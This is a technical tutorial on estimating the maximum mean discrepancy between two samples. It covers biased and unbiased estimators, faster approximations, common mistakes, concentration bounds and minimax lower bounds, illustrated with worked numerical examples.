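The biased estimate, MMD_b, is never negative because it is a distance. It is the exact MMD between the two samples when each is treated as a distribution with equal weight on its points.

The bias comes from the diagonals. Of the m² entries in the first table, m compare a point with itself. With a Gaussian kernel these entries all equal 1, whereas two independent draws from P have a lower average similarity. The same happens in the table for Y but not in the cross table, so the within-sample averages come out too high. On average, for a kernel with k(x, x) = 1,

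E MMD_b² = MMD² + (1 − E k(x, x′))/m + (1 − E k(y, y′))/n

For N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1) with η = 1, the true squared MMD is 0.0471. When both samples have m points, the biased estimate exceeds this by 0.845/m on average. This bias is about as large as the true value when m = 18 and falls below 0.001 when m = 1,000.

### Six numbers by hand

Let the samples be X = {0, 1, 2} and Y = {1, 2, 3}, and let the kernel be Gaussian with bandwidth 1. Points at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 have similarities of 1, 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011.

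Similarities within X:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| **1** | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 |
| **2** | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 |

Similarities within Y:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| **2** | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 |
| **3** | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 |

Similarities between X (rows) and Y (columns):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.011 |
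| **1** | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| **2** | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 |

Each within-sample table sums to 5.697, or 2.697 without its diagonal. The cross table sums to 4.708. The two estimates are therefore

MMD_b² = 5.697/9 + 5.697/9 − 2 · 4.708/9 ≈ 0.220

MMD_u² = 2.697/6 + 2.697/6 − 2 · 4.708/9 ≈ −0.147

The biased estimate of MMD itself is √0.220, about 0.469. This result can be checked quickly because the points 1 and 2 occur in both samples, so they cancel in the difference between the two sample embeddings, leaving only the points 0 and 3. The squared length of that difference is (2 − 2 · 0.011)/9, which is again 0.220.

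The unbiased estimate is negative because the shared points add two ones to the cross table, while the ones in the other tables have been removed. A true squared distance cannot be negative, but an estimate that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero when the true value is zero or close to it.

The biased estimate of 0.220 is not evidence of a difference, because two samples of three points from the same Gaussian with variance 1 give an average MMD_b² of 0.282, all of it bias. The unbiased estimate of −0.147 does not show that the distributions are equal, either. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the variance of the unbiased estimate. For two samples of three from the same Gaussian, the standard deviation is 0.286, so −0.147 is about half a standard deviation below the true value of zero. If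 P were N(1, 1) and Q were N(2, 1), the true value would be 0.177 and the standard deviation 0.407, so −0.147 would not be unusual in that case either. Both estimates need to be compared with a threshold that takes the sample size into account.

### Which estimate to use

The unbiased estimate is the better choice when sample sizes vary. Suppose a reference sample of 1,000 points is compared each week with the latest data, and the distribution stays the same. With the Gaussian distributions above, MMD_b² averages about 0.0013 in weeks with 500 new points and 0.0046 in weeks with 100, more than tripling only because there are fewer data. The unbiased estimate averages zero in both cases. It is also better for averaging results from many small batches, since averaging reduces noise but not bias.

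The biased estimate suits methods that need a real distance, such as those that rely on the triangle inequality. Either estimate works within a single permutation test, because the reshuffled samples are the same sizes as the originals, so their estimates have the same kind of bias.

Some software returns a third estimate, which Gretton and colleagues define for m = n. It is also unbiased, but it pairs xᵢ with yᵢ and omits the similarities k(xᵢ, yᵢ) from the cross table, so its value depends on the order of the data. For the six numbers in the order listed it is −0.064, and with Y listed as 3, 1, 2 it is exactly 0. In large samples the difference from the usual unbiased estimate is negligible.

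### The cost of comparing every pair

Both estimates compare every point with every other. This takes (m+n)(m+n−1)/2 kernel evaluations, or about 200 million for two samples of 10,000 points each, and the time for each evaluation is proportional to the number of coordinates d. Ten times as much data therefore takes about a hundred times as long. Memory use doesn't have to grow at this rate, because a program can sum the kernel values block by block without storing them all.

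One special case has an exact shortcut. For one-dimensional data and the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − y|/η), Bodenham and Kawahara found a method whose main cost is sorting the data, and Zhong and colleagues extend it to the variance. After sorting, let Rᵢ be the total similarity of the i-th point to all earlier points. Then R₁ = 0 and

Rᵢ = (Rᵢ₋₁ + 1) · exp(−(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)/η)

This works because moving one step to the right multiplies the similarity to every earlier point by the same factor. For X = {0, 1, 2} and η = 1, R₂ = 0.368 and R₃ = 1.368 · 0.368 = 0.503, which sum to 0.871, the total over the three pairs. Running the recursion on X, on Y and on the pooled data gives all three averages, because subtracting the two within-sample totals from the pooled total leaves the cross total. Data with several coordinates have no such ordering, so the general case requires an approximation.

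### The linear-time estimate

Gretton and colleagues' linear-time estimate uses each data point only once. It requires samples of equal size.

1. Take two points from each sample: x₁, x₂ and y₁, y₂.
2. Compute h = k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁).
3. Repeat with the next two points from each sample until the data run out.
4. Average the values of h.

Each h is an unbiased estimate of squared MMD, so the average of the h values is too. The program needs to store only a running sum and a count, so the method suits a data stream.

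The linear-time estimate is faster but noisier than the full unbiased one. For two samples of 1,000 from N(0, 1), with η = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.024 for the linear-time estimate and 0.0008 for the full one. If the second sample comes from N(0.5, 1), the standard deviations are 0.025 and 0.009, and the true value is 0.047. The linear-time estimate would often miss this shift, while the full estimate rarely would.

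The linear-time estimate compares better when data are plentiful and computing time is the constraint. The full estimate on 1,000 points per sample takes about two million kernel evaluations. The linear-time estimate can use a million points per sample with the same number of evaluations, which reduces its standard deviation for the shifted pair to 0.0008. Gretton and colleagues therefore recommend it for large volumes of data.

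Intermediate methods use more pairs than the linear-time estimate but fewer than the full one. One such method splits the data into blocks, computes the full estimate in each block and averages the results. Schrab (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, covers several of these schemes under the name "incomplete U-statistics". Users can get a more accurate estimate by allowing more computing time, but Domingo-Enrich and co-workers proved in 2023 that these schemes still need quadratic time to match the best achievable power.

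### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features approximate the kernel instead of skipping pairs. They apply to translation-invariant kernels, which are mixtures of waves with frequency weights Λ. If k(x, x) = 1, the weights add up to 1, so Λ is a probability distribution. The kernel k(x, y) is then the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over frequencies ω drawn from Λ. According to *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025), Zhao and Meng first applied them to MMD in 2015.

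1. Draw R frequencies ω₁, …, ω_R from Λ. For a Gaussian kernel, each coordinate of ω is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/η.
2. Replace every data point x with the 2R numbers cos(ωᵣ·x)/√R and sin(ωᵣ·x)/√R, using the same frequencies for both samples.
3. Average these vectors over X and over Y.
4. The squared length of the difference between the two averages approximates MMD_b².

Because cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the inner product of two feature vectors is an average of R random waves that approximates k(x, y). The running time is proportional to (m+n)Rd. Choi and Kim's *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) timed a single computation at a sample size of 500. The full estimate took 0.041 seconds, and the approximation took 0.0017 seconds with 200 features and 0.013 seconds with 1,000.

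The number of frequencies, R, limits the accuracy. Each frequency contributes a squared gap between 0 and 4 with mean MMD², so its variance is at most 4 · MMD². Averaging over R frequencies leaves an error of at most about 2 · MMD/√R in squared MMD, or about 1/√R in MMD. Choosing R proportional to the smaller sample size, n, therefore preserves the usual 1/√n rate. Choi and Kim prove the matching result for tests, but with this many frequencies the running time is quadratic again.

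Fewer frequencies suffice for many pairs of distributions. For the half-standard-deviation shift, 100 frequencies add an error of about 0.003 to a squared MMD of 0.047. Choi and Kim prove that for Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, a fixed number of features achieves the usual rate at any sample size. They also show that tests on sufficiently smooth densities can reach the best rate in less than quadratic time.

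However, no fixed number of features works for every pair of distributions. The two densities described earlier differ only at frequencies between 2 and 4 in absolute value. With a Gaussian kernel with η = 1, a random frequency falls in this range less than 5% of the time, so ten random frequencies all miss it with probability 0.63. When they do, the approximation contains no information about the difference, and more data cannot help. Choi and Kim prove that for any fixed R, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions that the test detects hardly more often than it raises a false alarm. If R grows with the sample size, no matter how slowly, the test eventually detects any given difference.

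In simulations, 200 features were enough to match the power of the full test on one-dimensional Gaussians, uniform distributions with small bumps and images of handwritten digits, but high-dimensional Gaussians required 1,000. Repeating the calculation with new frequencies shows how much the result depends on the draw, although several draws in a row can miss a rare frequency range.

### Nyström approximation

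The Nyström method selects a small number ℓ of sample points as landmarks, then approximates each sample's mean embedding by a weighted sum of the kernel functions centred on the landmarks.

1. Choose landmarks z₁, …, z_ℓ from the pooled sample.
2. For each landmark, compute its average similarity to X minus its average similarity to Y. Call the resulting list of numbers a. These are the values of the estimated witness function at the landmarks, before scaling.
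3. Compute the ℓ × ℓ table K_Z of similarities between landmarks.
4. The estimate of squared MMD is aᵀK_Z⁺a, where K_Z⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists.

The last step corrects for overlap, since two nearby landmarks carry nearly the same information. The calculation takes (m+n)ℓ kernel evaluations and about ℓ³ further operations. The method works with any kernel, whereas the Fourier method above requires a translation-invariant one.

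On the six numbers, the landmarks 0 and 3 give a = (0.330, −0.330) and an estimate of 0.220. This equals the exact biased value because the samples differ only at those two points. The landmarks 1 and 2 give only 0.125. The method projects the difference between the embeddings onto the landmarks' functions, and a projection never lengthens a vector, so poorly placed landmarks make the estimated distance too small.

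The number of landmarks needed depends on how many directions in the RKHS the data occupy. The eigenvalues of the data's covariance in that space measure the spread in each direction. Chatalic, Schreuder and colleagues (2022), in *Nyström Kernel Mean Embeddings*, analyse landmarks drawn uniformly at random. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, about √n·log √n landmarks per sample (roughly 460 for n = 10,000) preserve the 1/√n error. If the i-th eigenvalue falls only as i^(−1/γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the number rises to about n^(1/(2−γ))·log n, which saves nothing at γ = 1.

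The paper tested the rule on samples of 10,000 points from four real datasets. The rule held for audio features, locations and sensor readings. About 20 landmarks were enough for the sensor readings. The rule failed for 300-dimensional word vectors, where the error fell more slowly. The paper suggests slowly falling eigenvalues as one possible reason.

Choosing landmarks more carefully reduces the number needed. Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, favour points with high leverage scores, which the rest of the data represent poorly. For a bounded kernel, about n^γ·log n landmarks then preserve the usual rate. With γ = 1/2 and a million points, the leading factor drops from 10,000 to 1,000. Their experiments included simulated particle collisions in which one sample contained a small share of a new signal. For the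 same computing time, the test had about the same power as random Fourier features and more than a method that first compresses each sample. On datasets small enough to compute the full estimate, the approximation did not visibly reduce power.

All these methods are meant to match the full estimate's accuracy with less computation. *Kernel Quantile Embeddings and Associated Probability Metrics* (2025) notes that some estimators converge faster, but they need stronger conditions on the kernel and the distributions, and the computation they require grows at a rate between n² and n³. The full estimate is fast enough for a few thousand points, so there is little reason to approximate it.

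### Common mistakes

- **Mixing MMD with its square.** *Bayesian Learning of Kernel Embeddings* (2016) defines MMD as the squared distance, while Gretton and colleagues use the name for the distance itself. For the half-standard-deviation shift the two values are 0.047 and 0.217, so a threshold meant for one is useless for the other. Replacing negative unbiased estimates with zero, so as to take a root, brings back an upward bias.
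- **Comparing values across kernels.** On the six numbers, raising the bandwidth from 1 to 10 lowers MMD_b² from 0.220 to 0.010. A program that resets the bandwidth for each new batch therefore changes the measuring scale each time. Formulas also differ: Choi and Kim's Gaussian kernel has λ² where the one used here has 2η², and a constant in front, so the same nominal bandwidth gives different values.
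- **Scaling the two samples separately.** Subtracting each sample's own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation turns both X and Y into {−1, 0, 1}. The biased estimate is then exactly zero, and the shift has vanished before the comparison starts. Compute the scaling constants once, from the reference sample, and apply them to both.
- **Leaving out the scaling altogether.** If one feature is in grams and another in kilometres, the first may determine almost every distance, and the kernel will hardly respond to changes in the second.
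- **Using the wrong divisor.** Zeroing the diagonals but still dividing by m² and n² gives −0.447 on the six numbers, which is neither estimate.
- **Letting the samples overlap.** If the same records end up in both samples, each adds a self-similarity to the cross table and pulls the estimate down. In the hand-worked example the shared values were separate draws that happened to coincide, which is legitimate. Copies of one record are not independent draws, and they can hide a real difference.

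## How far the estimate can be from the true distance

An MMD computed from samples differs from the true MMD because the samples are random. In the running example, with P = N(0, 1), Q = N(0.5, 1) and a Gaussian kernel with η = 1, the true MMD is 0.217. With 1,000 points per sample, the estimate is typically off by about 0.02. The 0.02 comes from formulas that require knowing P and Q. Someone with only the two samples needs a limit on the error that holds for any pair of distributions, and a bounded kernel makes such a limit possible.

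For a kernel with values between 0 and K, Gretton and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|MMD_b − MMD| ≤ 2(√(K/m) + √(K/n)) + √(2K(m+n)/(mn) · log(2/δ))

Here MMD_b is the biased estimate after taking the square root, log is the natural logarithm, and δ is the risk of failure that the user accepts. The first term limits the expected error, and the second limits how far the actual error can rise above it.

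### Step one: the expected error

Write μ_X and μ_Y for the mean embeddings of the two samples, so that μ_X is the average of the functions k(xᵢ, ·). The estimate is the length of μ_X − μ_Y and the true distance is the length of μ_P − μ_Q. The lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the length of the difference between the vectors, so the error is at most ‖e‖, where

e = (μ_X − μ_P) − (μ_Y − μ_Q)

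The proof bounds the average of ‖e‖ in four moves.

1. Imagine a second sample X′ of m points from P and a second sample Y′ of n points from Q. The embedding μ_P is the average of μ_X′ over all such samples. By Jensen's inequality, putting μ_X′ in place of μ_P, and μ_Y′ in place of μ_Q, can only raise the average length.
2. The difference μ_X′ − μ_X is now an average of terms k(x′ᵢ, ·) − k(xᵢ, ·). Both points in a term come from P, so flipping the term's sign leaves its distribution unchanged. Multiply each term by a fair random sign σᵢ, either 1 or −1.
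3. The triangle inequality splits the result into four sums, two for P and two for Q. Each has the form (1/m) Σ σᵢk(xᵢ, ·), with n instead of m for Q.
4. The squared length of such a sum is (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ σᵢσⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). The terms with i ≠ j average to zero because the signs are independent. What remains is (1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ), which is at most K/m, so the average length is at most √(K/m).

Adding the four sums gives 2(√(K/m) + √(K/n)). Statisticians call the average length in the last step a Rademacher average. It measures how well the functions in the unit ball can match random signs, and so how easily they can fit noise.

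### Step two: McDiarmid's inequality

Replacing one point xᵢ with another point x̃ changes μ_X by (k(x̃, ·) − k(xᵢ, ·))/m. Both functions have length at most √K, so ‖e‖ changes by at most 2√K/m. Replacing a point in the other sample changes ‖e‖ by at most 2√K/n.

McDiarmid's inequality, from 1989, applies to any quantity computed from independent inputs. If replacing the i-th input changes the quantity by at most cᵢ, then the probability that it exceeds its expectation by more than ε is at most exp(−2ε²/Σcᵢ²). In this case the sum of the squares is

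m · (4K/m²) + n · (4K/n²) = 4K(m+n)/(mn)

and the probability is at most exp(−ε²mn/(2K(m+n))). The theorem doubles this probability. Setting the doubled value equal to δ and solving for ε gives the second term of the bound.

### From the bound to a sample size

For K = 1, m = n and δ = 0.05, the first term is 4/√n and the second is 3.84/√n, so the bound is 7.84/√n. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 therefore takes about 6,150 points per sample, and an error of at most 0.05 takes about 24,600. At n = 1,000 the bound is 0.248, which is larger than the MMD in the running example. Reducing δ takes fewer extra points than halving the error. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the required sample size by about 20%, and lowering it from 0.05 to one in a million slightly more than doubles the sample size.

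Much of this excess comes from loose constants. Gretton and colleagues use random signs because that argument also works for families of functions other than the unit ball of an RKHS. *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features* (2026) gives a shorter argument for a single embedding in an RKHS. The average of ‖μ_X − μ_P‖² is the variance of a mean of m independent vectors, so it is at most K/m, with no factor of 2. Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Muandet had already halved the constant this way in *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2016).

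Three changes tighten the bound for two samples:

- The errors of the two samples are independent, so their average squared lengths add. The average of ‖e‖ is then at most √(K/m + K/n), or 1.41/√n for equal samples with K = 1, instead of 4/√n.
- If the kernel is never negative, the functions k(x̃, ·) and k(xᵢ, ·) are at most √(2K) apart, not 2√K.
- The length ‖e‖ limits errors in both directions at once, so there is no need to double the probability, and log(1/δ) replaces log(2/δ).

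Together they give

|MMD_b − MMD| ≤ √(K(m+n)/(mn)) · (1 + √log(1/δ))

which is 3.86/√n in the case above. At n = 1,000 the limit falls from 0.248 to 0.122, so it is now smaller than the distance in the running example. The table shows the points needed per sample for K = 1 and δ = 0.05, rounded to three figures.

| Largest allowed error in MMD | Standard bound | Sharper constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,540 | 373 |
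| 0.1 | 6,150 | 1,490 |
| 0.05 | 24,600 | 5,970 |
| 0.02 | 154,000 | 37,300 |
| 0.01 | 615,000 | 149,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as much data in either column.

A large reference sample cannot make up for a small deployment sample. With a million reference points and 1,000 deployment points, the standard bound on the estimate's error is 0.151. An infinite reference sample would lower it only to 0.149, because the terms that depend on the deployment sample size remain.

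Even the sharper bound is well above the typical error of 0.02 in the running example. It has to hold for the worst pair of distributions, and it assumes that replacing any point could change the estimate by the largest possible amount.

### Why the dimension of the data does not appear

Neither step of the proof depends on the number of coordinates in a data point. The kernel turns each point into a vector of length at most √K, whether the point is a single number or an image with a million pixels. The proof uses only this bound and the independence of the points. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) describes estimating MMD with a bounded kernel as estimating a mean in a Hilbert space.

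That space may have infinitely many directions, and the sample mean is slightly wrong in each of them. The squared errors still have a finite total, because the variances in all directions add up to

v = E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′)

which is at most K. More directions only divide the same total more finely. The average squared error of μ_X is exactly v/m.

Suppose P gives equal probability to 10,000 categories, and the kernel is 1 for identical categories and 0 otherwise. A sample of 1,000 draws misses at least 9,000 of the categories, so its total variation distance from P is at least 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. The MMD between the sample and P is only about 0.03, and it would be about the same with a million categories. Wolfer and Alquier (2022) draw this contrast in *Variance-Aware Estimation of Kernel Mean Embedding*, noting that the error in total variation grows with the square root of the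 number of categories.

Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Muandet found that the 1/√n rate also does not depend on the smoothness of the kernel or the densities, and proved that no estimator can improve on it in the worst case. According to Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues, the rate for bounded kernels holds on any topological space, including spaces of strings or graphs. These results concern the error of the estimate, but the size of the true MMD can depend heavily on the dimension.

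### Two rates for the squared distance

Some papers say that squared MMD converges at a rate of 1/n, others at 1/√n. Both are right, for different cases. The sample embeddings differ by μ_P − μ_Q plus the error e, so

MMD_b² = MMD² + 2⟨μ_P − μ_Q, e⟩ + ‖e‖²

The length of e shrinks like 1/√n. When P and Q differ, the middle term shrinks at the same rate and dominates the error in large samples. When P and Q are equal, μ_P − μ_Q is zero, so the middle term vanishes and only ‖e‖² is left, which shrinks like 1/n.

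The unbiased estimate behaves in the same way. For two samples of n points, in the variant that pairs xᵢ with yᵢ, its variance is

4(n−2)/(n(n−1)) · V₁ + 2/(n(n−1)) · V₂

V₂ is the variance of the quantity h from the linear-time estimate. V₁ is the variance of f(x) − f(y), where f = μ_P − μ_Q is the witness function before scaling. If P equals Q, f is zero everywhere, so V₁ is zero and the standard deviation is proportional to 1/n. Otherwise, the V₁ term dominates when n is large, and the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√n.

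Increasing each sample from 1,000 to 100,000 points divides the estimate's standard deviation by 100 when both samples come from N(0, 1), from about 0.0008 to 0.000008. In the running example, the same increase divides it by only 10, from 0.009 to 0.0009. When the difference between the distributions is very small, the standard deviation at first behaves much as it does when there is no difference. For example, if the shift is 0.05 standard deviations instead of 0.5, the second term of the variance is larger than the first until each sample has roughly 670 points.

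Taking the square root turns the faster 1/n rate back into 1/√n. For two samples of 1,000 from N(0, 1), MMD_b² averages 0.00085, and the square root of that average is 0.029. With 100 times as much data, the root falls to 0.0029. An MMD estimate of 0.03 from two samples of 1,000 is therefore not evidence that the distributions differ.

### The Hoeffding bound for the unbiased estimate

The unbiased estimate has a bound of its own, for equal sample sizes m = n. Gretton and colleagues obtain it from a 1963 inequality by Hoeffding:

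Pr(MMD_u² − MMD² > t) ≤ exp(−t²⌊m/2⌋/(8K²))

where ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down. The same limit holds for errors in the other direction.

The proof starts with the linear-time estimate, which averages ⌊m/2⌋ independent values of h. Each value lies between −2K and 2K, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the stated probability. Shuffling the order of the points gives another linear-time estimate with the same bound. The unbiased estimate that uses every pair is the average of these linear-time estimates over all possible orders, and averaging cannot make the bound worse.

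The bound is the same for the linear-time estimate and the full one, even though the full estimate is much less noisy.

*Certifying quantum generative models beyond the Fisher trace* (2026) uses the inequality to calculate how many points each sample needs. With m ≥ 16K² · log(1/δ)/t² points per sample, the error in one direction stays below t. For K = 1, δ = 0.05 and t = 0.01, that is about 479,000 points. With 1,000 points per sample, the two-sided limit is 0.243, about five times the squared MMD of 0.047 in the running example. Squaring the limits from the McDiarmid bound gives a tighter result here. If MMD_b is within 0.122 of 0.217, its square is within 0.068 of 0.047.

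Fewer sample points are needed when the mean embedding of one distribution is known. In *Kernel Minimum Divergence Portfolios*, Chamakh and Szabó (2021) compare a sample of investment returns with a target distribution whose mean embedding they compute exactly. Only the sample of returns contributes noise, and the exponent in the bound improves by a factor of 2, which roughly halves the number of points needed for a given error and probability.

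### Using the variance of the data

The bounds so far replace v with its largest possible value, K. For N(0, 1) and a Gaussian kernel with η = 1, v is only 0.423. Wolfer and Alquier use Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, in place of McDiarmid's. Their result implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖μ_X − μ_P‖ ≤ √(2v · log(2/δ)/m) + (4/3)√K · log(2/δ)/m

The second term shrinks like 1/m and soon becomes negligible. This inequality bounds the error for one sample. The error e for two samples is also a sum of independent vectors, so the same inequality applies, with v_P/m + v_Q/n in place of v/m and the smaller sample size in the second term. In the running example, the new bound is 0.084 at n = 1,000, compared with 0.248 from the standard bound. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 720 points per sample instead of 6,150.

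In practice v is unknown, but it can be estimated from the sample. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, the estimate is 1 minus the average similarity between different points, which is already part of the MMD calculation. Wolfer and Alquier prove that for translation-invariant kernels, replacing v with this estimate only raises the constant in the bound's small second term from 4/3 to 16/3. At m = 1,000 this adds less than 0.02 to the bound. They compared the two kinds of bound in a simulated test of whether two-dimensional data came from a Gaussian with variance 1. The test using the variance-aware bound detected wrong variances more often, most clearly in small samples, though neither test was powerful. *Empirical Bernstein in smooth Banach spaces* (2024) also reports that using an estimated variance gives narrower limits for Gaussian-kernel embeddings of coin tosses and of uniform data.

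The gain depends on the bandwidth η. In ten dimensions with η = 1, two independent draws from a standard Gaussian have an average similarity of 0.004, so v is almost 1 and the gain is close to zero. If η² = 2d, where d is the dimension, v stays below 0.4 for every d.

A wider kernel always lowers v, which shrinks the bound, but it also lowers the distance. In the running example, raising η from 1 to 10 reduces the variance-aware limit at n = 1,000 from 0.084 to 0.017, but the MMD falls from 0.217 to 0.049, so the limit has hardly improved relative to the distance.

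### Trying several kernels, or training one

Every bound above assumes that the user fixed the kernel before looking at the data. Someone who computes the MMD with a hundred bandwidths and keeps the largest value will tend to pick a bandwidth whose estimate is too high by chance.

For a finite list of r kernels, a union bound solves the problem. If each kernel's bound has a failure probability of at most δ/r, all r bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Since δ appears only inside a logarithm, the bounds widen only modestly. With a hundred kernels, all bounded by 1, the standard bound rises from 7.84/√n to 9.76/√n. The same method works for one kernel and many distributions, for example when an analyst compares fifty groups of users with one reference sample.

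A kernel with trainable parameters belongs to an infinite family, so a union bound over its members is impossible. One remedy is to pick a finite set of kernels such that every member of the family is close to one of them, apply the union bound to that set, and add an allowance for the approximation error. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends a 2020 bound of this type to samples of different sizes. The extended bound depends on the harmonic mean of the sample sizes m and n, 2/(1/m + 1/n), which is about 198 for samples of 10,000 and 100.

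Ni and Huo (2024), in *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics*, instead keep the kernel fixed and first transform the data with a function from some family, such as a neural network that turns images into features. Their bound holds for all functions in the family at once, provided the family's Rademacher average, or a similar average with Gaussian weights in place of random signs, is finite. Linear projections and neural networks both meet this condition.

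The bound becomes looser as the family of kernels becomes more flexible. When the finite set has to cover a network's parameters, the logarithm of its size grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. With more trained parameters than data points, the bound usually exceeds the largest possible MMD and so guarantees nothing. Training the kernel on one part of the data and computing the MMD on another avoids this problem, because the kernel is chosen without using the second part. The bound for a single kernel then applies, with the size of the second part as the sample size.

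### Unbounded kernels

With an unbounded kernel, replacing one point can change the estimate by any amount, so McDiarmid's inequality no longer applies. The average squared error of μ_X is still v/m as long as v is finite. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error then exceeds √(v/(mδ)) with probability at most δ. For small δ this bound is much weaker than McDiarmid's, because it contains 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). It also depends on v, which can be very large even when the sample shows no sign of it.

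Suppose a quantity is 10,000 in one case out of 10,000 and zero otherwise, so its mean is 1. A sample of 1,000 has a 0.90 probability of containing only zeros. When it does, the estimate with a linear kernel is off by 1, even though the estimated variance is zero.

Assumptions about the tails can give useful bounds for unbounded kernels. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues report that the rate of 1/√m + 1/√n still holds if the length of k(x, ·) has subexponential tails, meaning that the probability of very large values falls at least exponentially. *Nyström Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2024) makes a somewhat stronger tail assumption for the unbounded kernels in Stein tests and then applies Bernstein's inequality.

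Chamakh and Szabó study the kernel exp(bxy), with b > 0, when one embedding is known. They require exp(λx²) to have a finite average for every λ, which even Gaussian data do not satisfy. The probability of an error above t with m samples is then at most C/(tᵖ · m^(p/2)) for any chosen p ≥ 2. The constant C depends on p, the kernel and the unknown distribution P, so the bound shows how fast the error shrinks as m grows but cannot be used to calculate the sample size needed. No finite sample can confirm the tail condition or the existence of the mean embedding, so a bounded kernel is safer for monitoring.

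### Repeated users and time series

Independence is the assumption that deployment data break most often. Ten thousand requests to a model may come from 500 people, each of whom asks similar things again and again. If every user contributes c points, the average squared error of the sample embedding is

(v/m) · (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how much more alike two points from the same user are than two points from different users. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if each user repeats one identical request. With c = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the factor in brackets is 6.7, so 10,000 requests carry about as much information as 1,490 independent ones.

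Averaging the functions k(x, ·) within each user first gives a guarantee that doesn't require knowing ρ. The averages for different users are independent, and none is longer than √K, so both steps of the original proof still hold with the number of users in place of the number of points. Here the guarantee is the one for a sample of 500. If some users are far more active than others, weighting users equally changes the distribution under study from that of a typical request to that of a typical user.

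A time series has no such natural groups, since each point may depend on everything before it. Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications*, assume that this dependence fades with time. Their proof cuts the series into blocks of τ consecutive points and takes every second block. These blocks are τ points apart, so they are almost independent. The remaining blocks form a second such set. The proof bounds the error of each set and adds the two bounds to cover the whole series, but each set has only n/(2τ) blocks, or 100 for 10,000 points and τ = 50.

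Treating the blocks as independent adds 2(n/(2τ) − 1) · β(τ) to the probability of failure. The mixing coefficient β(τ) is the largest error in the probability of an event that can result from treating stretches of the series τ steps apart as independent. With 100 blocks, τ = 50 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives a guarantee only if β(50) is below about 0.00025.

In the worst case the error is of order √(τ/n), the same as with only n/τ independent points. The Bernstein form is often better, with a main term of order √(τV/n), where V is the average covariance between the embedded points within a block. If neighbouring points are only weakly correlated, V is small and the main term comes close to the 1/√n of independent data. The dependence then matters mainly in a second term of order τ/n. Users can estimate V from the kernel values within the blocks, but they cannot determine β from a single series.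 Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge that users have to set β largely by what seems plausible.

Their bounds also cover series whose distribution changes over time, in which case the estimate applies to the average distribution over the period. If the data follow P for six days and Q on the seventh, with equal traffic each day, the MMD between P and the whole week is one seventh of the MMD between P and Q. In the running example that is 0.031, only slightly more than the 0.029 typical of two independent samples of 1,000 from the same distribution.

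## Why no estimator converges faster, and what the rate leaves out

The error bounds for the usual estimators of MMD shrink like 1/√n. No other estimator using the same samples can improve on that rate in the worst case.

The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which the worst-case error of any estimator can shrink as the samples grow. The worst case matters because a program that ignores its data and always prints 0.217 is perfect for the running example and useless for almost every other pair. To show that nothing beats the rate 1/√m + 1/√n, one has to find constants c > 0 and p > 0 such that, for large samples, every estimator M̂ meets some pair P, Q with

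Pr(|M̂ − MMD(P, Q)| ≥ c(1/√m + 1/√n)) ≥ p

### Le Cam's two-point method

The standard tool is a method that Lucien Le Cam published in 1973. It compares two cases, each consisting of a pair of distributions, and the MMD values of the two cases differ by 2s. If we guess the case whose value is nearer to the estimate, we guess wrong only when the estimate is off by at least s. An estimator whose error is usually smaller than s would therefore reliably tell the two cases apart, which is impossible when the samples look nearly alike in both.

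The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence makes "nearly alike" precise, and it adds up over independent draws. If the total over all the data is at most α, then by Pinsker's inequality no event can differ in probability by more than √(α/2) between the two cases. The probabilities of a wrong guess in the two cases therefore sum to at least 1 − √(α/2), so in at least one case the estimate is off by s or more with probability at least (1 − √(α/2))/2.

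Tolstikhin and colleagues apply the method to a biased coin in their paper on mean embeddings, and the argument carries over to MMD. Suppose Q is a fair coin toss between two data points x and v, and both samples have n points. In one case P is the same fair coin, so the MMD is zero. In the other, P lands on x with probability 1/2 + δ, where δ = 1/(3√n), and the embeddings of P and Q differ by δ(k(x, ·) − k(v, ·)). With a Gaussian kernel and points many bandwidths apart, the length of this difference is √2·δ, or 0.471/√n. Each toss adds at most 4δ² to the KL divergence, so n tosses add at most 4/9 whatever n is. Therefore, for any estimator, the error is at least 0.236/√n with probability at least 0.26 in at least one of the two cases.

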